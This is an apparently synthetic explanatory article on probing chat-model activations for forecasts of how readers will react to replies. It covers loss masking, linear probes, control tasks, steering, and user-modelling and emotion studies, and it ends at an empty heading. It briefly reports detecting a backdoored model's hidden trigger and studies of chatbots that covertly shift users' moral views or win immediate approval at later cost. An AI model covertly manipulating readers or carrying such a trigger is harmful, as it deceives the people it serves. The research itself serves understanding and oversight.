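# Searching language model activations for predictions of how a reader will react to a reply

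## How activations are read in a chat model

A chat model is a large language model that people use by exchanging messages with it. As it computes a reply, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at every step. Researchers can train small classifiers, known as probes, to recover information from these activations. They do not yet know whether the activations include a prediction of what the reader (a user, the target of a persuasive message, or a grader) will think, feel or believe after reading the reply.

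### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, and the model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every position in the text keeps its own running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. A layer doesn't replace that vector. It adds to it:

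hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁) + MLP(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, Attn is the output of the attention block, MLP is the output of a small feed-forward network, and h′ₗ is the vector after attention has added its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that attention mostly moves information between positions, while the feed-forward network transforms what is already at one position and often supplies stored facts. Because each block adds its output to the vector, the vector at layer 20 is the starting vector plus whatever twenty layers have added, which makes it convenient to read.

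An attention mask blocks each position from drawing on later ones (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). The vector at a token can therefore depend only on that token and those before it, so the last token of a passage is the only one with access to the whole passage. If a vector at the end of a reply correlates with what the user typed next, the information has to come from the conversation up to the end of that reply.

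### Where the reply begins and ends

A chat model reads a conversation as one sequence of tokens. A chat template turns the list of messages into that sequence and inserts control tokens to show who is speaking. The formats can differ a good deal, even between models built from the same base. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, compares two such models, one that marks where the user's messages start and stop and one that labels each speaker. When a reply is due, the software usually appends the tokens that open an assistant turn. If it leaves them out, the model may continue the user's message instead, which shows that a chat model can still write the user's side.

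The last token before the reply is a sensible place to look for anything the model has prepared about its answer, because the model has the whole conversation available there and must produce the first word next. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They took eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the reply's, and measured emotion-related directions at the punctuation ending the user's message, at the colon after the word "Assistant", and across the first 20 tokens of the reply. Values at the colon correlated with values in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for values at the user's punctuation. The gap is large, though it comes from only eight prompts.

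Some templates have no opening tokens for the assistant, so the last token before the reply belongs to the marker that closes the user's message. Researchers often choose which layer and position to read by trying many and keeping the best. Barez and colleagues describe work on refusal that did this across many layers and several positions after the user's instruction. A combination chosen this way will look better than it is unless someone checks it on fresh data.

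The last token of the reply is usually an end-of-message marker. At that token, the model has processed the entire reply but none of the reader's response, so a prediction of how the reader will react to this particular reply is most likely to appear there. Before the reply begins, any such prediction would have to be about an answer that doesn't exist yet. Generation normally stops as soon as the model emits the end marker, so a researcher who wants activations at that token has to run the finished conversation through the model again.

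### What each training stage rewards

A chat model is first pretrained to predict each next token in an enormous body of text, including conversations. Every token counts towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so pretraining directly rewards predicting how one speaker will answer another. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that predicting what a person will write next often requires some representation of that person's emotional state, since a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one.

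Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example conversations in the chat template. Here developers often count only the assistant's tokens. In the notation of *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), lightly simplified, the loss for one conversation is

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) / Σₜ mₜ

where xₜ is the token at position t, and the mask mₜ is 1 for assistant tokens and 0 for everything else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason: the model should learn to write responses, and training it to predict the user's question wastes effort.

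Recent models follow this recipe. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of one open model. The version that answers directly is fine-tuned with loss on every assistant turn and all other tokens masked, while the version that reasons first has loss only on the final assistant turn and its reasoning. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) also masks the system prompt and the user's message when fine-tuning Qwen3 models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) lists masking among the ways its fine-tuning differs from its pretraining. But masking is optional. According to *SFT Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a popular fine-tuning tool, developers have to switch on assistant-only loss for conversations, though the tool leaves the prompt out of the loss by default when the data is already split into prompts and completions. Anyone who finds a forecast of the user's next message inside a chat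 model should therefore check how the model was fine-tuned before explaining where the forecast came from.

Masking removes the direct training signal for predicting user messages, but it doesn't delete what the model learned in pretraining. The user's tokens still shape the vectors from which the model writes its reply, and training adjusts how the model processes them. A first reply also gets some training signal from a second reply later in the same conversation, because attention reaches back to it. But the user's actual message is in the context by then, so an earlier forecast of that message would help little.

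Developers can also reverse the loss mask. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained models to play the user by putting the loss on the user's turns in real chat logs, including the marker that ends each turn. These models are explicitly trained to predict the user's next message, which makes them a natural comparison for an ordinary assistant.

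The final stage of training is usually reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the better ones more likely. For Mellum 2, the developers sampled 16 replies per prompt and compared each reply's score with the average of the others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model trained on people's judgements, so a model that can anticipate those judgements has an advantage. The Mellum 2 developers instead used programmatic checks, such as unit tests for code, to avoid noise from a learned reward model. Even so, their system includes a language model that grades free-form answers and, unlike a unit test, acts as a reader.

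### The linear probe

The standard tool for reading activations is the linear probe. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, write it as

p = softmax(Wh + b)

The vector h comes from one layer at one token. W holds a row of weights for each class (say, "persuaded" and "not persuaded"), b adds a constant per class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts only W and b to reduce the average cross-entropy loss −log p(y) over the training examples, where p(y) is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. With two classes, this is equivalent to finding one direction in activation space and a cut-off along it.

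Such probes take little data and compute to train. Jaipersaud and colleagues trained theirs on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with roughly 100 conversations per class. A probe can run after every token, after every turn, or once at the end of the conversation. A simpler version needs no fitting and uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes as the direction.

For yes-or-no labels, researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off. For graded quantities, such as the strength of an emotion, they usually report the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1.

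### Why a probe can succeed for the wrong reason

A probe can find information that the model never uses. The residual stream accumulates whatever the layers write into it, and nothing guarantees that a later layer picks a given piece up. Barez and colleagues are strict about this: a successful probe supports the claim that the activations encode a property, and does not support the claim that the model relies on it. (Failure is weak evidence too, since the information may be there in a form that the probe cannot extract.)

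One example is a model with a hidden trigger that switches it to harmful behaviour. A simple difference-in-means detector, built from question-and-answer pairs that contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour, separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. Its developers suggested that the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions separate them. The detector can therefore work as an alarm, but its accuracy is little evidence of what the chosen direction does in the model. To find that out, researchers have to intervene, for instance by erasing the information or copying it from one run into another, and see whether the output changes.

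Another worry is that the probe learns the task itself instead of detecting something the model already represents. Activations preserve much of the text that produced them, so a flexible enough probe with enough data could learn almost any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed the now-standard check. Their real task was to label each word with its part of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word gets which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

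| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look identical on the real task alone. The control shows that the large nonlinear probe could have got most of its score by memorising, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. The control can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 vs. 96.6), but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4).

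*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unnatural because they give each word a fixed label, while a real word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reran a control task on a model with random weights and found that accuracy dropped substantially. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe, so low selectivity suggests a problem with the probe but doesn't prove one.

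The check also needs adapting for conversations, where the label belongs to a whole exchange and not to a word. With 200 training conversations and a vector of about 3,000 numbers, a linear probe can fit essentially any labelling perfectly, including a random one. Its training score is therefore worthless, and it has to be tested on conversations left out of training. Even then, it may succeed by using an irrelevant feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a probe that could succeed just by detecting position in the text, so it shuffled the labels among examples at the same position and trained a second probe on those. The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. A persuasion probe could rely on the turn number in the same way. Shuffling of this kind cannot show that the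 activations hold more than the visible words already reveal. That requires a text baseline, which is a predictor given only the words.

### Steering and the two kinds of autoencoder

Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. It replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. The direction can come from a probe's weights or from the difference between two average activations. Adding or removing a "refusal" direction can strongly change how often a model refuses requests. A consistent effect is evidence that the direction influences behaviour, though it may not be the whole mechanism.

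Probes and most steering vectors require someone to decide in advance what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate network trained to reconstruct each activation accurately by combining a few entries from a large learned dictionary. People or other models then name each entry by looking at the text that activates it most. The dictionary can have gaps, and some entries are hard to name.

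*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses ordinary text as the intermediate representation instead. One language model turns an activation into a written description, a second turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. The finished versions recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. Training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they do contain invented details. The general theme is more trustworthy than the specifics, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be right. The descriptions can also be used to steer the model. In a description of a half-finished rhyme, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and added the resulting difference to the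 model's activations. This worked about half the time.

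## Four things a probe might be detecting

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell, from a chat model's activations, which readers will be pleased with a reply, and it scores well on new conversations. The probe could get that score by detecting any of four things: a prediction of the reader's reaction, the reader's mood before the reply, the warmth of the reply, or a forecast of the word "thanks".

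### The symbols

Let c be the context, which is everything in the conversation before the reply, and let r be the reply. The present reader state, S₀, is what the reader believes, feels or wants before reading r. The post-reply reader state, S₁, is what the reader believes, feels or wants after reading r. The next message, U, is what the reader writes back. As a running example, take a user who shares a short story and asks if it is good.

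| Target | In the example | Where a label could come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S₀, present reader state | The writer is nervous about the story | Asking the writer before the reply |
| S₁, post-reply reader state | The writer is pleased, or hurt | Asking the writer after the reply |
| U, next message | "Thanks, I'll fix the ending" | The chat log |
| Properties of r | The reply is warm and full of praise | The text of the reply |

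The model writes r from c alone. The reader starts in S₀, reads r, ends in S₁, and may then write U. The model never observes S₀ or S₁ and hasn't yet seen U, so its activations can hold at most estimates of these three. But once the reply is finished, properties of r such as its warmth are facts about text the model has already processed, so a probe that finds warmth at the last token has not found a prediction.

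S₀ and S₁ are easy to confuse because most replies don't change a reader much, so the reader's present state is a good guess at the later one. Persuasion studies include cases where this guess fails. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how much they agreed with a UK policy stance on a scale from 0 to 100, had them talk by text with an AI or human persuader, and asked again. Of the people who opposed the stance at first, 48% supported it after talking with the AI. A probe that correctly detected their initial opposition (S₀) would be wrong about S₁ for nearly half of them.

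S₁ also has parts that can change independently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of five AI models and three kinds of conversation. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In a second experiment, how much people said they had learned correlated with attitude change at 0.85, but not reliably with behaviour, which included signing a petition. Signing a petition is therefore poor evidence of what someone came to believe, and a label for S₁ has to specify which part it covers.

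### Before the reply exists, and after

Before the model has written anything, a forecast of S₁ has to average over the replies it may write:

P(S₁ | c) = Σᵣ P(r | c) · P(S₁ | c, r)

Here P(r | c) is the probability that the model writes reply r. Once the model has written the reply, the sum reduces to P(S₁ | c, r), the forecast conditional on that reply.

Now put numbers on the short story (they are invented). The model will praise the story with probability 0.7 and criticise it with probability 0.3. The writer will be pleased with probability 0.9 after praise and 0.2 after criticism. Before the reply, then,

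P(pleased | c) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

After the model has written its reply, the forecast probability that the writer will be pleased is 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the reply, and is not 0.69 in either case. Partway through the reply, the forecast averages over the ways the reply could still end, since criticism may still follow an opening compliment.

The averaged forecast depends on both the reader and the model. If the model's probability of giving praise rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the forecast rises to 0.83 even though the writer hasn't changed. If instead the writer takes criticism better and is pleased with probability 0.4 after receiving it, the forecast rises to 0.75 even though the model's plan hasn't changed. For writers who all react like the original one, the forecast is 0.2 + 0.7p, where p is the probability of praise. Because the forecast rises with p, a probe that recovered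 only p would rank these conversations in the same order as one that recovered the forecast, and the two would have the same AUROC.

Reading the activations after the reply removes the uncertainty about which reply the model will write, but those activations also reflect the reply's text. If praise usually pleases people, a probe that only detects praise will predict pleasure well.

The definitions constrain a perfect forecaster. Its conditional forecasts, averaged over many replies sampled from the model, should match the averaged forecast (0.69 in the example). Its estimate of S₀ should stay the same while the model writes, because the reply comes from c and adds no new information about the reader. Its forecast of S₁ should change a lot. A language model's activations may not meet these constraints.

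A forecast of the next message can be split in a similar way:

P(U | c, r) = Σ P(S₁ | c, r) · P(U | S₁, c, r)

where the sum runs over possible states S₁. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, used the same split to build models that play the user. Before writing the user's next message, their simulator writes a hidden evaluation of the reply, with a thought and a rating. The final term in the formula is where manners and haste come in, since two readers in the same state may write quite different things. The formula doesn't require a model to work this way, though. A model could often forecast U well from patterns in the text, with no estimate of S₁ in between.

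### Readers who pull the targets apart

Suppose the model criticises the story, and the writer is hurt but politely answers "thanks". The writer's state S₁ then includes hurt that their answer U doesn't show. A model could predict the "thanks" perfectly without representing the hurt. The properties of r don't determine whether the writer is hurt, because a reply can be gentle in every sentence and still hurt.

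In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with one of 20 models about tasks of their own choosing and record their reactions to its replies in notes the model couldn't see. In one conversation, an inexperienced traveller asked for help preparing for a trip and got a standard checklist. The traveller complained in a note that the answer was generic and didn't take into account the conference the trip was for. Their next message to the model contained no complaint and only asked for a structured breakdown.

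A language model scored how much of each private reaction appeared in the user's next message, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage), and the average was 2.00. This average slightly exaggerates the gap, because 72% of the reactions were plain approval, which a satisfied user has little reason to mention. The gap is clearer for dissatisfaction, which appeared 1,000 times in the private notes and 450 times in the messages from the same conversations. Three leading models of the time also tried to infer the reactions from the conversation, plus the next message if there was one, and scored 2.54 out of 5 for similarity to what people had recorded. Recording a reaction may change it, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, and people can only report what they notice.

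Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, studied the same gap in reverse. They took ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them, and trained classifiers to predict those marks from the user's next message. The metric was the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing scores the share of positive cases, which was 17.8%. The best classifier that saw only the next message scored 33.1%, and the same classifier scored 32.0% when it saw only the reply before that message. U therefore revealed little about S₁, and hardly more than r did.

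A message's wording doesn't always show whether the user is dissatisfied. One dissatisfied user wrote "5 more" after writing "10 more" the turn before. The data also contain nearly identical messages where only one came from a dissatisfied user. The exact percentages are unreliable because there are only 107 conversations, and messages from one conversation could be in both the training and the test set, which would tend to make the classifiers look more accurate than they are.

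When a silent reader reads the verdict on the story and closes the window, S₁ exists but there is no U. A researcher could treat "writes nothing" as one possible value of U, but then a writer who got exactly the help they wanted would have the same value as one who gave up in disgust. Silent readers are common. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found that about a third of conversations in logs from a coding assistant inside Google consisted of a single user message. In longer conversations, U is also missing after the last reply.

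When developers train a model on human judgements, a grader scores the reply without ever writing in the chat. The grader's verdict is part of the grader's S₁, and again there is no U. The grader also wrote none of c, so the context offers few clues to the grader's S₀. Because the grader and the writer both read the reply, a forecast of S₁ is ambiguous unless it specifies whose state it predicts. For example, if the developers have told graders to reward honest criticism, a grader may approve of a reply that hurts the writer.

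Graders also create the opposite difficulty. When one grader scores thousands of replies under fixed instructions, S₀ hardly varies, so nearly all the variation in the verdicts comes from r. It is then very hard to distinguish a probe for the verdict from a probe for the properties the grader rewards. Replies that graders disagree on are more useful for separating the two. If the grader is a unit test, S₁ is undefined.

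The last hard case is a reader whose opinion changes later. The model praises the story, and the writer is delighted and sends warm thanks. A week later an editor rejects the story, and the writer resents the praise. S₁ and U agreed on the day, but the writer's later state matches neither, even though r is the same. S₁ therefore needs a specified time. When none is given, S₁ means the state right after reading, before anything else has happened.

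Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make the same separation in their mathematics, with one symbol for a person's internal state right after the interaction and others for what follows. They also measured the difference in an online shopping task. Participants asked a chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and participants rated again. Average satisfaction fell from 3.74 to 2.65 with a model trained on immediate feedback, and went from 3.69 to 3.71 with one trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes. The immediate ratings for the two models are nearly the same, so a probe trained on those ratings would be unlikely to separate the models.

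People's beliefs can shift without affecting how they rate the chatbot that shifted them. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people judge how immoral various acts were, on a 9-point scale, and then discuss some of them with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their judgement. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later, among the 47 who came back. The last two figures don't differ significantly, so this is better evidence of a lasting shift than of a growing one. Yet participants rated this chatbot about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one that had not discussed morality. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway, but ratings in the neutral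 condition stayed stable, and Teng and colleagues report further checks against drift as the explanation.

Some of the change over a week may be unpredictable from c and r, even in principle. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate the same written research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating hardly changed, but the agreement between each person's two ratings was only moderate (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect). Such variation would limit any probe's score on later verdicts, however good the model's forecast.

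### Labels inferred from the next message

Researchers rarely have a private record of what readers thought, so they may infer a reader's reaction from the next message in the chat log instead. Nam and colleagues did this to find conversations worth a closer look, because developers at Google used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on only 0.6% of turns. They sampled 372 developers and had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rate the sentiment of each prompt that followed a reply, on five levels from extremely negative to extremely positive. They treated that sentiment as a signal of satisfaction with the reply. About 7% of turns were rated negative and 1% positive, which gave them more than 13 times as many signals as the buttons.

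As a probe label, this rating is a label for U, because the rating prompt contains only the text of the developer's message. A probe trained on these labels would detect the tone of the next message, even if a researcher called it a satisfaction probe. Readers who replied politely would count as satisfied even if they weren't, and readers who didn't reply would be missing from the data.

Nam and colleagues checked their labels against human judgement. Two of them read 50 turns from each sentiment category, in context, and the automatic labels matched their final ones 75% of the time. But they also had to judge from the text. Their protocol treats "thanks!" as a sign that the developer is satisfied, and likewise moving smoothly on to the next step. When a message was ambiguous, they could look at the assistant's next reply and count an apology as evidence that the developer was unsatisfied.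 The labels can therefore partly reflect what the model wrote later, and a probe trained on them could succeed by predicting when the model will apologise.

The 75% therefore measures how well one reading of the conversation matches another. The thumbs ratings are closer to an independent check, since the developers gave them directly. They agreed with the sentiment labels more often than chance, but only 32 turns were positive or negative on both measures. Nam and colleagues are careful to offer the method as a filter for finding examples, to use alongside other signals.

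*WildReward* (2026) applies different rules to the same kind of evidence. It trains reward models on satisfaction inferred from users' messages, and the labelling model is instructed not to assume that users are satisfied just because they continue with the topic. A follow-up question with no clear cue counts as neutral. So a developer who moves on to the next step without comment could be labelled satisfied under one set of rules and neutral under the other, even though the message and the developer's state are the same. The stricter rule avoids some false positives, but it can't reveal that a user who writes "thanks" is hurt.

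Having a language model write out the reader's thoughts has the same problem. Naous and colleagues note that users may not express their evaluation in the next message, but they had no private evaluations to train on. Instead, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 238,636 evaluations from chat logs that included the users' messages. It labelled 84.6% of the reactions neutral, 14.2% critical and 1.3% praise. These labels look like S₁, with first-person thoughts and a rating from 1 to 5, but their information about the reader comes from the conversation. A better test used a separate set of 909 conversations that real people had rated. The trained simulators' ratings correlated with the human ones at between 0.38 and 0.40, depending on the simulator's size. The simulators can therefore forecast real judgements to some extent, but not well enough to replace asking people.

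### Asking the reader

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people directly what they thought of models' replies. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, got up to four replies to each from different models, and rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" before writing anything further. The dataset has 68,371 rated replies. Each rating comes from the person who asked the question, and it doesn't depend on how they phrase their next message, so a polite participant can rate a reply near "Terrible" and still write "thanks".

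Because several replies answer the same prompt from the same person, the data also hold c constant while r varies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 replies from opening turns and found a median gap of 52 points, on a scale from 1 to 100, between the best-rated and worst-rated reply in a conversation. The participant's mood coming into the conversation can't explain a gap that large between replies to one prompt, so something about the replies must. The ratings correlated with measurable features of the replies, such as length and formatting.

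The rating still depends on the reader as well as the reply. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. A forecast of S₁ should reflect this difference between readers, which a probe that detected only length would miss. But such differences are hard to use for prediction. With about six conversations per participant, information about the individual improved the prediction of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

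*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) also collected direct ratings throughout conversations. Its 115 participants, all native Chinese speakers, rated their satisfaction with 8,060 replies and separately marked hallucinations (invented or false content). This is useful because the same person gave both a judgement about r and a report of S₁. Participants rated 6,799 of the replies 4 or 5 out of 5, so a probe that always predicted "satisfied" would be right 84% of the time.

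A direct rating still covers only part of S₁. Users rate the reply itself on the PRISM slider, so the writer of the short story might rate a criticism "Perfect" and still be miserable about it. To detect that misery, researchers would have to ask how the writer feels before and after the reply, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they asked about policy. Their conversations had a median of six turns, however, so they measured change over a whole conversation. Labeling a single reply would require asking just before and just after it, which would interrupt the writer a lot.

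## The reader's present state and the model's planned reply

Asking people how they feel after each reply gives good labels for S₁, but a probe trained on those labels can still score well by detecting something other than a prediction of S₁. The most likely alternatives are the model's estimate of the reader's current state and the content and tone of its planned reply. There is good evidence that activations contain information about both.

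### Who the reader is

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model. Suitable conversations with real, labelled users weren't available, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations in which the user belonged to a chosen group. To each conversation they added the start of a sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes on the activations at its last token. On conversations left out of training, accuracy at the best layer ranged from 94% for gender to 98% for age.

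That added sentence practically prompts the model for the answer, so the probe may show what the model can work out on request, not necessarily what it works out during an ordinary reply. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem with a second set of probes, trained on the last token of the user's message with nothing added. These probes were right 91 to 96% of the time.

The same directions also changed the model's replies. For each attribute, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, and steered the model towards opposite groups, such as older adults and adolescents. They then had GPT-4 match the replies to the groups. It was right for 80 to 93% of the questions with the first set of probes and for 93 to 100% with the second, which read the attributes slightly less accurately. Guessing would give 50%. In one case, the unsteered model suggested both direct and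 connecting flights to Hawaii. After steering towards low socioeconomic status, it replied that there were no direct flights.

Chen and colleagues found that the probes' accuracy generally rose with depth. They took this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text, since in that case the early layers should do as well as the late ones. But accuracy could rise with depth even if the probes relied only on the user's words. The added sentence always ends in the same word, so the vector at that token starts out the same in every conversation. Attention then brings in information from earlier tokens, which makes anything the user's words reveal easier to read.

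The words may well give away a lot here, because the instructions for writing the conversations asked for the user's attribute to show. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading any probe score against two reference points:

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well a chosen set of simple inputs, here the wording, can predict the target. The ceiling is how well the full input can predict it, and the headroom is the gap between them. Garg computed floors from the text alone for four well-known claims based on probes, including the claim that models represent their users' demographics. Some of the claims held up, while the text largely explained others. If the wording of a conversation predicts the user's age or education almost as well as a probe does, there is hardly any headroom, and the probe's accuracy cannot establish that the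 model represents its user. Nor can it establish that the model doesn't, since a model with an excellent representation of its user would produce the same scores. The steering results are better evidence than the probe's accuracy because they don't depend on the floor.

The reference points also help explain why a score changes. Garg trained small transformers on a statistical task where both points could be calculated exactly. On a new kind of data, a probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about what the probe was predicting. The share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower R² was not a sign that the representation had broken down. The score of a probe for readers' reactions could fall in the same way when the probe is moved from talkative users to terse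 ones.

Later work uses real conversations and a different kind of label. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to capture the model's own belief about the user, which may be wrong. They gave three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 58,000 real chats and adversarial prompts. For each chat or prompt, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 user attributes, some demographic and some closer to a state of mind, such as how far the user trusts AI. They used the model's probabilities for the options as the labels.

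They then compressed the activation at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers and added these, through a learned map, to the activations of a second copy of the model. The second copy received the multiple-choice question but not the conversation. Training adjusted only the two maps, to minimise

L = E[ D_KL( b ‖ b̂ ) ]

where b is the first copy's distribution over the options, b̂ is the second copy's, and D_KL measures how far they differ. The second copy can match the first only if the 128 numbers carry the belief.

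Editing those numbers changed the model's answers about its user. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits flipped 78% of the answers towards the chosen value, compared with 21% for steering on the raw activations and 13% for a random direction of the same size. The edits weren't very selective, since answers about attributes that Holmov and colleagues hadn't targeted flipped 37% of the time. They also found that changing the model's estimate of the user's intent changed whether it refused a harmful request, even when the request stayed the same.

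Probes trained on artificial users may work poorly on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user, as in earlier work. On Llama-3.1-8B, these probes had a macro-F1 (performance averaged over the possible answers, with a maximum of 1) of 0.99 on other prompts with cues, but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 there. The test favours this second set because their training labels, like the test labels, were the model's own answers, but the first set's drop from 0.99 to 0.43 is still too large to dismiss.

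Reading a reply doesn't change anyone's age or education, so a probe for these attributes is not a probe for S₁. It could still be mistaken for one. If older users in a dataset tend to give higher ratings, a probe that detects only age will predict satisfaction better than chance. Comparing two replies to the same person rules this out, because the person's age and education are the same for both. Mood is harder to control for, since a reply can change it.

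### How the reader feels now

The most detailed study of emotion in a chat model's activations is by Sofroniew and colleagues, published in April 2026. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. In each story, a character feels the emotion, but the text doesn't use the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, then over all stories for that emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. They then removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues. This gave them one direction per emotion, and the reading at a token is the activation's projection onto that direction.

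These directions respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great, have just taken some Tylenol for pain, and want help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening, and the rest of the message is the same. In the later layers, the reading for "terrified" was higher for the larger dose.

The terror reading doesn't reflect the user's present feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the reading on the user's words as the model's assessment of the situation, and the reading just before the reply as preparation for a concerned answer. It could also reflect how the user will feel on learning about the overdose, which would be a prediction of S₁. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a dangerous dose makes the situation alarming and the reply urgent, and will also frighten the user.

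The test described earlier does more to separate the user's present state from the planned reply. It used eight prompts where the user's emotion should differ from the reply's. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency, and in another, the user is sure their chest pains are nothing. Readings at the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant" correlated at only 0.11. The reading for "loving" rose between the two tokens in all eight cases, whatever the user was feeling.

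So the activations at the token before the reply don't just repeat the user's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues chose these prompts to make the user's and the assistant's emotions differ, so the figure of 0.11 is not a general estimate of how the two are related. In most of their other examples, the user and the assistant would likely have similar emotions, as when someone's daughter takes her first steps. A probe trained on ordinary chats could therefore use either the user's emotion or the assistant's.

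The readings are also local, tracking whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. In 16 short passages, two people felt different emotions, and a later sentence mentioned both people again. When the text returned to a person, the reading for that person's emotion rose in the later layers, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model apparently retrieves a person's emotion when it is relevant and doesn't have to represent it at every token. A probe at the end of a reply may therefore miss the reader's mood if the mood isn't relevant at that token, even though the model could retrieve it one token later.

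Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a persistent emotional state. They generated dialogues of five kinds, in which a character expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated, and trained a single probe to tell which of 15 emotions the character had. On dialogues left out of training, its accuracy ranged from 39% (neutral topics) to 83% (discussing other people), compared with 6.7% by chance. They then ran the probe over a large collection of natural documents. The passages with the highest readings had little emotional content, and the readings were very low overall. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues, a problem that testing only on those dialogues would have missed.

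Sofroniew and colleagues found directions relevant to the writer who is hurt but answers "thanks". These directions respond when someone deflects an emotion, for example by staying calm where one would expect anger. They came from the dialogues in which characters hid what they felt, such as an employee who is desperate after missing a promotion but discusses it calmly with a colleague. A model with such directions has at least some of what it would need to distinguish a reader's state from their words. But a description at the start of each dialogue had already specified the hidden emotion, so the model didn't have to predict one that a reply would cause.

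### Two speakers, one emotion each

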